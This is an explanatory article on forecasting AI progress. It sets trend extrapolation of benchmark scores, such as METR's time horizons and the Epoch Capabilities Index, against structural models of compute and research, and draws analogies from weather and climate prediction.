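# Trend extrapolation and structural modelling in forecasting AI progress

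## How weather forecasts and climate projections differ, and where AI forecasts fit

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do by a given date, or when they will gain a given ability. Governments, companies and safety researchers plan around these estimates, which vary widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research institute RAND, examined forecasts of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at human level. Early in 2026, prediction markets and models based on computing power pointed to the 2030s. The median answer in the latest large survey of AI researchers was 2047, compared with 2060 in a survey one year earlier. The forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions and partly because they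 use different methods.

Most quantitative forecasts need a measure, and a common one is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, such as 500 programming problems, each with tests that a correct program passes. Forecasters watch the scores of frontier models, the most capable models of their time. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but stopped being one as stronger models came out. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which was about 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 in 2020.

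Trend extrapolation fits a curve to the past values of some such measure and extends that curve, without modelling what causes the rise. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) describe it as the most widely used statistical forecasting technique. They cite a well-known success in which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the 1995 edition of their AI textbook, plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997.

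A structural model forecasts AI progress from its causes. It might use yearly spending on chips, the price of computation and the number of researchers to estimate training compute and improvement in algorithms, then use those estimates to predict the performance of future models. The compute-centric models in the RAND review are of this type. Structural modelling and trend extrapolation overlap, because modellers often estimate next year's spending by extending a trend.

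### Two kinds of predictability

Meteorologists have worked for half a century with a distinction that looks similar. In *Climatic Predictability*, Lorenz (1975) defined two kinds of climatic prediction. Predictions of the first kind describe how the climate will change over time from the present. Predictions of the second kind describe what the climate would be like if some outside condition changed, for example if carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Lorenz pointed out that the carbon dioxide example is not a forecast of the coming decades unless somebody also predicts that carbon dioxide will double. Later writers extended "prediction of the first kind" to any forecast that starts from an observed state, including ordinary weather forecasts; *Weather, Climate and the Nature of Predictability* uses the term this way.

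Weather forecasts that start from the present state of the atmosphere have a limited range because small errors grow. Two nearly identical states become increasingly different, and no instruments are precise enough to show which is the true one. Lorenz estimated that such errors double every two to four days. If errors only doubled at this rate, forecasts could be extended indefinitely, because each halving of the initial error would add one doubling time. The limit comes from motions too small to observe or simulate. Errors in these motions reach full size within a fraction of a day and spread to larger motions, so after about a day even a forecast that began with a perfect large-scale picture is off by about one degree in temperature and one metre per second in wind. These errors then double roughly every three days, until the forecast is no better than a realistic weather map picked at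 random.

Lorenz concluded that day-to-day weather cannot be predicted more than a few weeks ahead. *Lorenz's View on the Predictability Limit of the Atmosphere* traces the familiar two-week figure instead to work that Jule Charney and colleagues published in 1966, with an error doubling time of five days. The limit may not be absolute. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports that when researchers used a machine-learned model to adjust the starting conditions, forecasts of past weather kept some skill for at least 33 days. This shows that such starting conditions exist, but not how to find them at the time of a forecast, and part of the gain seems to come from cancelling the model's own biases.

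We can still forecast that July in Paris will be warmer than January, because the height of the sun governs the statistics of July weather, whatever order the days come in. Climate scientists apply the same reasoning to the next century. The *Glossary* of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, includes this point in its definition of chaos. Under that definition, tiny differences in a system's starting state limit how well one can predict its state at a given time, but its statistics may still be predictable from changes in outside conditions.

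The answer, however, depends on those conditions. A climate prediction, in the IPCC's usage, starts from a particular state of the climate and estimates how the climate will evolve over a season or a decade. A climate projection is the simulated response to a scenario, meaning an assumed path of emissions and land use. Nobody can derive the emissions of 2070 from physics because, according to the IPCC's *Framing, Context and Methods*, they depend on societal choices that are still unknown. Modellers therefore run the same model for several scenarios and report a result for each. If emissions take another path, the projection has not failed. A fair test would put the real emissions into the model and compare its output with the observed temperatures.

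AI forecasts also have such conditions, though they are often unstated. The condition can be explicit in a structural forecast, as in "if training compute doubles every year until 2030, models will reach a certain level of capability." An extrapolated curve holds only if whatever has driven it so far keeps growing as it has, even though the forecast looks unconditional.

### Which uncertainty dominates when

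How much the emission scenario matters depends on how far ahead one looks. Hawkins and Sutton (2009) measured this in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, using 45 simulations from 15 global climate models and three emission scenarios. They split the uncertainty in temperature forecasts into three parts. Internal variability is how much the climate would fluctuate even if outside conditions stayed constant, and it can reverse a warming trend for a decade or so. Model uncertainty is the difference between the forecasts of models given the same emissions. Scenario uncertainty is how much the forecasts differ because of the emissions assumed.

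The arithmetic is simple. Hawkins and Sutton drew a smooth curve (a fourth-order polynomial) through each simulated series. The scatter of the yearly values around the curves gives the internal variability *I*. The spread of the curves from different models within a scenario gives the model uncertainty *M*, and the spread between the scenario averages gives the scenario uncertainty *S*. Each is a variance, and on the assumption that the three are independent, they add up to the total *T* at lead time *t*:

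*T*(*t*) = *I* + *M*(*t*) + *S*(*t*)

*I* stays constant while *M* and *S* grow, so the share of internal variability shrinks although its size does not.

For decade-average regional temperatures, internal variability made up 40 to 60 per cent of the total uncertainty in most regions in the first decade ahead. In the fourth decade, differences between models were the largest source almost everywhere. In the ninth, the emissions scenario was the largest source over much of the globe, though at high latitudes the models still differed by more than the scenarios did. Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020) repeated the analysis with newer models in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*. They found the same order for global temperature, with the scenario becoming the largest source around mid-century. Before then, projections under different scenarios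 overlap heavily. In the simulations the IPCC compares, the slowest-warming run under the highest emissions warms less by 2041–2060 than the fastest-warming run under the lowest.

Relative to the size of the expected change, the total uncertainty in global temperature falls until about 40 years ahead and then rises. This relative uncertainty is high at first because the change is still small compared with the noise, and it rises later because the scenarios diverge. A forecast can therefore be more informative at medium range than at short range.

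Lehner and colleagues also tested the method against seven sets of simulations, in each of which a single model runs many times from slightly different starting points. The smooth-curve method worked well for global averages, with a possible bias below 20 per cent. For smaller areas such as the British Isles, the bias could reach 50 per cent, because a curve fitted to one run also follows natural swings that last for decades, which are then counted as a response to emissions. They also caution that nobody has assigned probabilities to the scenarios, so the average over all of them is no more likely to come true than any single one.

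### The AI counterparts

In AI, the counterpart of internal variability is anything that moves a score without a change in the underlying rate of progress. Developers release models at irregular intervals, so the record score can stay flat for months and then jump. A curve fitted just after a jump will be steeper than one fitted just before it. Benchmark scores also vary by chance. On a test of 200 questions, a model with a true success rate of 70 per cent will typically score about three percentage points too high or too low.

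The British Isles problem is worse for AI forecasts, because with only a few years of scores, it is hard to tell a spurt caused by one new training method from a lasting change of pace. Lorenz noticed that persistent deviations in the climate make the near future easier to predict, but make it harder to work out from a simulation of limited length how the system responds to changed conditions. A short benchmark record presents the same difficulty.

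Model uncertainty appears when two forecasters enter the same compute and number of researchers into their models but get different rates of progress. For example, only one may assume that each improvement in algorithms takes much more research than the last. Better data would not settle all such differences quickly. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

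Scenario uncertainty covers investment and policy, such as whether companies keep raising their spending on data centres or governments restrict chip sales. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to write such conditions into the question and to ask how a timeline would shift under different investment or diplomatic scenarios.

These parts may well dominate in the same order for AI as for climate, but not on the same timescale. Hawkins and Sutton found that their scenarios, which begin in 2000, gave nearly identical temperatures until about 2025, because the climate responds to emissions with a delay. A cut in AI investment would also take time to have an effect, since data centres take a year or more to build and large training runs take months, but the delay would probably be a few years at most. AI forecasters therefore face scenario uncertainty early, and it is harder for them to handle.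 A climate modeller can take the emissions path as given, whereas investment in AI responds to AI progress and sometimes to forecasts of it. Forecasts have influenced an industry in this way before. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recount that Gordon Moore's curve for the number of transistors on a chip proved so accurate that the semiconductor industry's association wrote it into its official roadmap.

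### What an extended curve resembles

Weather forecasting, like climate projection, uses models of causes rather than trend extrapolation, even though it covers the near future. A modern weather service estimates the present state of the atmosphere, then solves physical equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture, step by step, until it reaches the forecast date. Its model shares most of its physics with a climate model, but starts from different information and answers a different question. Even machine-learned weather models that skip these equations still rely on physical models for their training data and, generally, their starting states (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*).

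Meteorology has simpler relatives of trend extrapolation, such as the persistence forecast, which predicts that tomorrow's conditions will be the same as today's. It needs no physics, and meteorologists use it as a baseline that a serious forecast has to beat. It can be very good for things that change slowly. Lorenz thought persistence might work for sea-surface temperature at moderate range, and remarked that predicting that the next ice age will not have begun a century from now would almost surely be an excellent forecast.

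Nowcasting, the forecasting of the next few hours, takes the idea further. In its classic form, a forecaster finds the rain on the latest radar images, measures its speed and direction, and assumes it will keep moving the same way. Extrapolating an AI trend makes the same assumption about a growth rate, so a quantity that has doubled every six months is expected to keep doubling every six months. Over the first hour or two, radar extrapolation can beat a full weather model because it starts from exactly the rain that is there. Later it does worse, because showers grow and die and the method doesn't represent the causes.

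A structural model of AI can combine features of a weather forecast and a climate projection by starting from the present level of capability and also responding to assumed investment. Hawkins and Sutton favoured climate forecasts of this mixed type, which begin from the observed state of the climate, particularly the oceans. They report that in one such system, starting from observations halved the error variance of global temperature forecasts in the first decade.

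AI forecasters disagree about the time horizons and questions for which a model of causes beats a fitted curve. For the best score on an existing benchmark three months from now, the curve is probably hard to beat. It can't be used to predict the effect of halving investment, because investment is not one of its variables. Much of what governments and companies want to know falls between these two cases, where a structural model is not automatically better. Lorenz warned that a relation that fits the data well can become quite poor outside their range. Some climate models of the time derived the Earth's reflectivity from its temperature, using a formula based on measurements from a warm period that might not hold in an ice age. Structural models of AI have a similar weakness, because their estimates of how much progress a given amount of research produces come largely from years in which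 people did nearly all of the research.

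## The case for extrapolating benchmark trends

Extending a benchmark trend doesn't require an estimate of how much progress a given amount of research produces. Frontier models improve for many reasons, including more chips, better training methods and better tools built around the models. Nobody can measure these contributions separately with much confidence, because companies keep much of this secret and the causes affect one another. A new training method, for example, may help only with more chips. The combined effect, however, appears in public test scores.

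Some simple algebra makes the argument more exact. Suppose that a model's ability h depends on its training compute C and the quality of its algorithms A in this way:

h = C^a × A^b

If C and A grow exponentially at yearly rates u and v, log h rises in a straight line with slope a·u + b·v. A structural modeller has to estimate all four numbers, but someone who fits a line to log h needs only the slope, which can be estimated directly from the data and includes the effect of any cause the modeller left out. The line can also stay straight when growth in one input slows, if growth in another speeds up enough to compensate.

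Supporters of this approach also like that its forecasts can be proved wrong quickly. A forecast of next year's benchmark scores can be checked within a year, while a forecast for 2050 may go unchallenged for decades.

The best-known trend of this kind is the time horizon, which the evaluation group METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) introduced in March 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50 per cent. The AI Futures Project, the team behind the scenario *AI 2027*, called METR's tasks "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", a view cited in Transformer's critical article *Against the METR graph*.

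METR chose task length because AI agents seem to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with any single step, according to its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Measuring tasks by how long they take humans also puts very different tasks on one scale. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (May 2025) calls human time a common currency and takes the clear trend as a sign that it measures something real.

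### How METR measures a time horizon

The method comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. One task of about an hour is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does it. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. A computer can score all of the tasks.

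METR first hired professionals, with about five years of experience on average, and timed them on the tasks. It recorded more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The length t of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no human times and used their own estimates.

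Next, the researchers connect each model to a scaffold, which is software that lets the model use tools and returns the results to it. Each model then attempts every task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, the pass mark is roughly what a skilled person achieves.

They then fit a curve for each model that relates its chance of success p to the length of the task:

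p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Kwa and colleagues write the same curve as σ((log h − log t)β), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). When the task length t equals h, the probability of success p is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. A larger β makes success fall more steeply as tasks get longer. For a model with h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, the curve gives an 82 per cent chance of success on a one-hour task and 30 per cent on a 48-hour task.

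These probabilities are averages over tasks that differ a lot in difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Still, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, finds a good overall relation between task length and difficulty, with a kink between 2 and 30 minutes.

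The last step is to fit a straight line through the logarithms of the frontier models' horizons, plotted against release date:

log h = c + d × date

The doubling time is log 2 divided by the slope d. The horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2, in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, in April 2025, which is nearly twelve doublings in about six years. The line fitted to all the frontier models gives a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95 per cent interval of 166 to 240 days.

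METR fits an exponential because it matched the data up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve did. METR sees no slowdown that would justify an S-shaped curve, and the ceiling of such a curve would depend on tiny differences in the early data anyway.

### Why the slope is firmer than the level

Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of this line more than the horizon of any particular model. If all the human times were twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be twice as long too. This would add log 2 to every point on the chart, moving the line up without changing its slope.

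*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) supports this. The reanalysis allowed for people who failed, for tasks with few human attempts, and for tasks whose lengths METR had only estimated. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two workers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR may also have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks. This could bias the estimated doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test for it.

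The trend also passed some checks in the original paper. Kwa and colleagues left out the shortest tasks, fitted a line to models from 2023 to 2025, and found that it agreed with the trend since 2019. They also scored the longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar pace on both.

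Growth on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, was also exponential, but faster. The time horizon doubled around every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for the 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues suspect that part of the gap arises because the time estimates for the easiest SWE-bench problems seem too short. This would make older models look weaker than they were and later growth look faster.

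### From 50 to 80 per cent

A 50 per cent chance of success isn't much use for work that has to be right, so METR also reports an 80 per cent horizon. It follows from the same fitted curve. Setting p to 0.8 gives

1 + (t/h)^β = 1/0.8 = 1.25

so (t/h)^β = 1/4, and the 80 per cent horizon is

t = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, the 80 per cent horizon is about 1.2 hours, a tenth of the 50 per cent horizon. In the original paper, the 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50 per cent ones, which corresponds to β between about 0.8 and 1.

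The same formula shows why METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon. For this example model it would be about 20 seconds, and a few broken tasks or a small change in the shape of the curve could alter it completely. METR says that measuring it properly would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

The 80 per cent horizon doubled every 204 days, almost exactly as fast as the 50 per cent horizon. The formula explains this if β has stayed roughly the same from model to model, because one horizon is then a fixed fraction of the other. The gap can then be expressed as a delay. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* treats it as about two doublings, so a model 14 months later succeeds four times out of five on tasks that today's model completes half the time. At β = 0.6 the gap is 3.3 doublings, or 23 months at the same pace.

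### How the doubling time has changed

METR has revised its estimate as new models arrived and as it replaced and added tasks. The main figures cover different periods and different tasks:

| Estimate | Tasks | Models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, March 2025 | 170 | Frontier models, 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days |
| Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | 228, but older readings for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | 2019 to late 2025 | 196 days |
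| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2023 | 228 | 2023 to late 2025 | 131 days |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2024 | 228 | 2024 to late 2025 | 89 days |
| Update of November 2026 | Much longer and more open-ended tasks added | Public models | 3.6 months, about 110 days |

For Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

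Part of the drop from 207 to 131 days comes from the change of tasks rather than faster progress. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks lowered it to 131 days for nearly the same models, because they reduced the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent. METR believes the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and so have a slightly different trend.

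The rest of the drop comes from the choice of starting year. Under both sets of tasks, the doubling time is shorter when the line starts in 2023 than when it starts in 2019, and shorter still when it starts in 2024. One would expect this if progress had sped up, although the later lines are fitted to fewer models. Kwa and colleagues had already noticed that o3 lay above the long-run trend, but they had little confidence in a separate line for 2024 and 2025 because they had only seven frontier models to fit it to.

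The 3.6-month doubling time comes from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original suite, and some that depend on judgement, where models remain weaker. The new doubling time is about half the original. It lies between the Time Horizon 1.1 figures for models since 2023 and since 2024, so it confirms the faster pace of recent years but does not show a further acceleration. Horizons grow about 3.3-fold in a year if they double every seven months, and about tenfold if they double every 3.6 months.

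### One scale from many benchmarks

Any fixed set of tasks eventually saturates, meaning that the best models score so high that their results no longer separate them. METR keeps its trend going by adding longer tasks, but it reported in its *February 2026 progress report* that even the enlarged suite was nearly saturated. The research group Epoch AI gets around the problem by linking many benchmarks into what it describes on its *Epoch Capabilities Index* page as a single scale for comparing models over time.

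Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index, usually shortened to ECI. Every model m has an ability C, and every benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = σ(α(C − D))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. The slope, α, depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, α is large and scores rise quickly once models reach that level, whereas questions that range from easy to very hard give a small α and a slow rise.

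Ho and colleagues put GPT-4 at 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 at 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, the formula gives GPT-4 a score of 31 per cent and GPT-5 a score of 79 per cent. On a much easier benchmark both would score close to 100 per cent, and it would be hard to tell from the scores which is better.

The abilities, difficulties and slopes are all unknown beforehand, so a computer estimates them together. It starts every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty on extreme values. The data were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. A model from 2021 and one from 2025 may have no benchmark in common, but models released in between connect them, because some were tested on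 the older benchmarks and some on the newer ones.

The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling both and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore fix one benchmark, a test of everyday reasoning called WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published ECI uses the same approach with a different scaling and newer data.

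The fitting procedure uses no data on release dates or computing power, yet the abilities of the best models lie close to a straight line over time. They rise by 0.55 units a year (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 0.67), and a year's rise is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. This is good evidence for extrapolating the trend, because the method could just as easily have produced a bend or a plateau.

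The scale also agrees fairly well with METR's time horizons. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from ability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60 per cent of the models with both measures, and tested it on the rest. Ability accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in log horizon, compared with 75 per cent for scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and a median of 62 per cent for the 18 benchmarks with enough data. By this conversion, a gain of 0.55 units a year means that horizons double about every four months, though Ho and colleagues round this to five in the main text.

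Ho and colleagues forecast by extending the line. Three years at 0.55 units a year would take the best models to about 4.4 by October 2028, a gain of roughly three times the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. That score converts to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Judging by their formula, these seem to be weeks of round-the-clock time, so the figure shouldn't be compared directly with METR's working month. The interval spans more than a factor of ten because the conversion is exponential, which turns a modest uncertainty in ability into a large one in task length.

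### A worked forecast

METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, so 16 hours is a sensible starting point for extrapolation. Kwa and colleagues chose a working month of 167 hours as the target, partly because a new employee starts to be productive after about a month, so a model with that horizon might be able to learn a job as a person does.

The number of doublings needed is

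log₂(167/16) = log₂(10.4) ≈ 3.4

The doublings needed take about 24 months at seven months each, or about 12 months at 3.6 months each. An error in the starting point changes the forecast by less. If the real horizon today were 8 hours instead of 16, the forecast would need one more doubling, which adds seven months at the slower rate or 3.6 months at the faster one.

The choice of success rate matters as much as the choice of trend. With β = 0.6, the model with a 16-hour horizon at 50 per cent success has a horizon of about 1.6 hours at 80 per cent. The 80 per cent horizon would need 6.7 doublings to reach a working month, which would take about 47 months at the slower rate and 24 at the faster.

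Kwa and colleagues made the same kind of forecast in 2025. Their central date for a 50 per cent time horizon of 167 hours was the middle of 2029, with an 80 per cent interval about two years wide. Under the faster trend of 2024 and 2025, much of the probability moved to 2027 and some to late 2026. Starting from o3's horizon of 110 minutes and doubling every 207 days gives the end of 2028. The fitted line gives a later date because o3 was above it. Forecasters who agree on the doubling time can therefore differ by months, depending on whether they start from the newest model or the fitted line.

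*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, extends the trends in METR's 50 and 80 per cent time horizons to estimate when they will reach a working day, week, month and year. It excludes models with horizons above 16 hours. It also tests the method on past data by fitting a line only to earlier models and using it to predict the results of later ones. The paper presents its dates as conditional on the trend continuing, not as a forecast of when AI will replace software products.

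Live forecasts can be checked very soon after they are made. On 14 January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra extended the long-run trend from Claude Opus 4.5, which then had the longest horizon at about five hours, to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent growth might be faster than that trend, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours. Seven weeks later, METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and the forecast already looked much too low (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The new measurement was very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but it gave Cotra a reason to change the forecast ten months before it was due.

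### What the forecasters say they leave out

METR's tasks are nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, which its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) calls an important limitation of the original work. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A forecast of 167 hours on software tasks therefore can't be applied directly to legal work or laboratory research.

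The horizon is also based on how long tasks take people who know their profession but are new to the particular project. Kwa and colleagues found that such contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers of METR's own code to fix the same problems. The models' results fitted the contractors' times. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can replace a day of an experienced employee's work. It also doesn't mean that the model runs unattended for eight hours, since models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

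Real work also rarely comes with automatic scoring. It often involves other people, changing circumstances and a need for high reliability. Kwa and colleagues say these differences cast doubt on whether the gains on their tasks will carry over to real work. METR later found that models did substantially worse when it judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

Ho and colleagues make a different simplification by treating ability as one number, though they say this is "of course not the case". Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The newest benchmarks may also be easier than the index suggests, because few models have scored well enough on them to determine their difficulty.

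The intervals around these forecasts leave out much of the uncertainty. In the METR paper, they reflect the choice of tasks and models, the variation between runs and some details of the fitting. Kwa and colleagues say that most of their uncertainty is about whether the tasks resemble real work and whether the trend will change. They expect that training models to act over many steps, and later automating AI research, would probably speed up the trend, while limits on the growth of computing power could slow it down. Ho and colleagues call their extrapolation naive because it does not account for what drives the trend.

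## The case for modelling what drives AI progress

A structural model, unlike an extended curve, can show how a shortage of chips would affect AI progress. A forecaster lowers the computing power in the model and traces the effect. Sarma and colleagues think officials have made little use of forecasts partly because forecasts seldom address such questions. An official who learns that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening still doesn't know whether any available decision would change that chance.

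The AI Futures Project starts its forecasts from METR's trend. However, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives two reasons to model causes instead of simply extending the trend: slower growth in computing power and AI that speeds up research. METR had already named both influences.

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made the general argument that a relation fitted to past data can fail once a government acts on it, because it depends on what people expect. In the United States, unemployment had tended to be low in years of high inflation, and some economists concluded that a government could create more jobs by accepting more inflation. But once a government raises inflation on purpose, workers and firms allow for it when they set wages and prices, and the extra jobs disappear.

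METR's trend also depends on people's decisions. Companies raised their spending as models improved, and moved researchers to whatever method was working. If a government capped the size of training runs, companies would probably put more effort into efficient algorithms, and the old relation between date and capability would no longer apply. Lucas's remedy was to model the decisions. That is hard to do for AI companies, and most of the models below take spending as given.

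### What happens outside familiar conditions

Weather forecasting lets researchers test fitted relations against causal ones, because machine-learned models and physical models now forecast the same weather. The machine-learned models learn from past data how one state of the atmosphere follows another.

*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) compared three leading machine-learned models with HRES, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' physical model. The machine-learned models were trained on weather from 1979 to 2017. Across all conditions in 2020, they beat HRES on wind speed at nearly every lead time, and two of the three beat it on temperature at most lead times.

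The researchers then selected cases where 2020 broke the local record from the training years for that calendar month: 162,751 for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. HRES forecast these better than the machine-learned models at almost all lead times, and its advantage was largest only a few days ahead. The machine-learned models forecast heatwaves as too cool and cold spells as too warm, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. They behaved as if their forecasts had a soft limit near the most extreme value in their training data.

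Testing only on events that happened can favour a model that forecasts extremes too often. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on cases where the forecast itself exceeded the record, and HRES still performed better.

Other researchers tested the same weakness by withholding the strongest hurricanes from the training data of a model called FourCastNet. Zhang and colleagues report that the model forecast such storms significantly better when its training data included them. Machine-learned models don't always fail on new events, though. GraphCast, for example, predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, possibly because it had learned from similar storms in other regions.

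This is good evidence that a correct causal model can predict new conditions better than a model that fits past data more closely. It is weaker evidence for structural models of AI progress. HRES can handle a record heatwave because the same physics applies on hot and mild days, but nobody has equations for research that are nearly as reliable. A fitted line also fails differently from a neural network, because it has no ceiling and can overshoot as easily as undershoot.

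### From brain comparisons to models of research

*Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage, 2015) called for models of AI progress that include hardware as an explicit variable and some measure of the human effort that goes into algorithms. At the time, there was little formal analysis of what drove progress, and most predictions were dates for "human-level AI".

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report used the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning one with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra counted better algorithms as extra computing power. Forecasters call the combined quantity "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. The report's median date for transformative AI was 2050.

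Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model kept the comparison with the brain and also accounted for AI helping with research. Davidson divided research on chips and software into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute it would take to go from automating 20 per cent of them to automating all of them. GATE, which Epoch AI published in 2025, uses a similar method and also models how automation affects the wider economy.

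With Davidson's preferred settings, the 2023 model forecast artificial general intelligence in 2040. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected, and according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, updating those inputs moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median settings give 2034. Inputs alone can therefore make a structural forecast wrong by ten years, but forecasters can at least find the wrong input and replace it.

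### How research feeds back on itself

Davidson's model and its successors share an equation that economists use for technological progress in general. Let S be software efficiency, so that when S doubles, developers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. Let R be research effort. Then

growth rate of S = k × R^λ × S^(−β)

where k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort at one time helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better.

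If research effort grows at a steady rate, software settles into steady growth too. The growth rate of S can only stay constant if R^λ rises exactly as fast as S^β, which means that

growth rate of S = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

The ratio λ/β, called r or the returns to research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. One way to estimate r is to divide past growth in software efficiency by past growth in research effort. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, does this using the number of human researchers to represent effort. It concludes that software probably improved faster than effort grew, which would put r above 1.

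The equation also shows what happens when growth in an input slows. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) applies it with computing power for experiments as the only research input. If the growth rate of that computing power halves, the growth rate of software eventually halves too, in addition to the direct loss of training compute. In this model, a chip shortage therefore also slows the algorithmic progress that supporters of trend extrapolation might hope would make up for it.

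Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to S. Putting S in place of R gives

growth rate of S ∝ S^λ × S^(−β) = S^(λ−β)

With λ = 0.65 and β = 0.5, r is 1.3. A tenfold rise in S multiplies the growth rate by 10^0.15, or about 1.4, so each doubling of S takes about 10 per cent less time than the one before. With λ = 0.35 and the same β, r is 0.7. A tenfold rise in S then multiplies the growth rate by 10^(−0.15), or about 0.7, so each doubling takes about 11 per cent longer than the one before.

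The border lies at r = 1, and acceleration of this kind, without more chips, is called a software intelligence explosion. Below the border, the feedback still slows the fall in the growth rate. If research effort stayed fixed while S rose tenfold, the growth rate would fall to 10^(−0.5), or about 0.3, of its starting value, instead of 0.7.

Above the border, the equation can't hold indefinitely. If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the length of the first, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Real software can't become infinitely efficient, so the model in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* includes a limit on efficiency, and the returns to research worsen as software approaches it.

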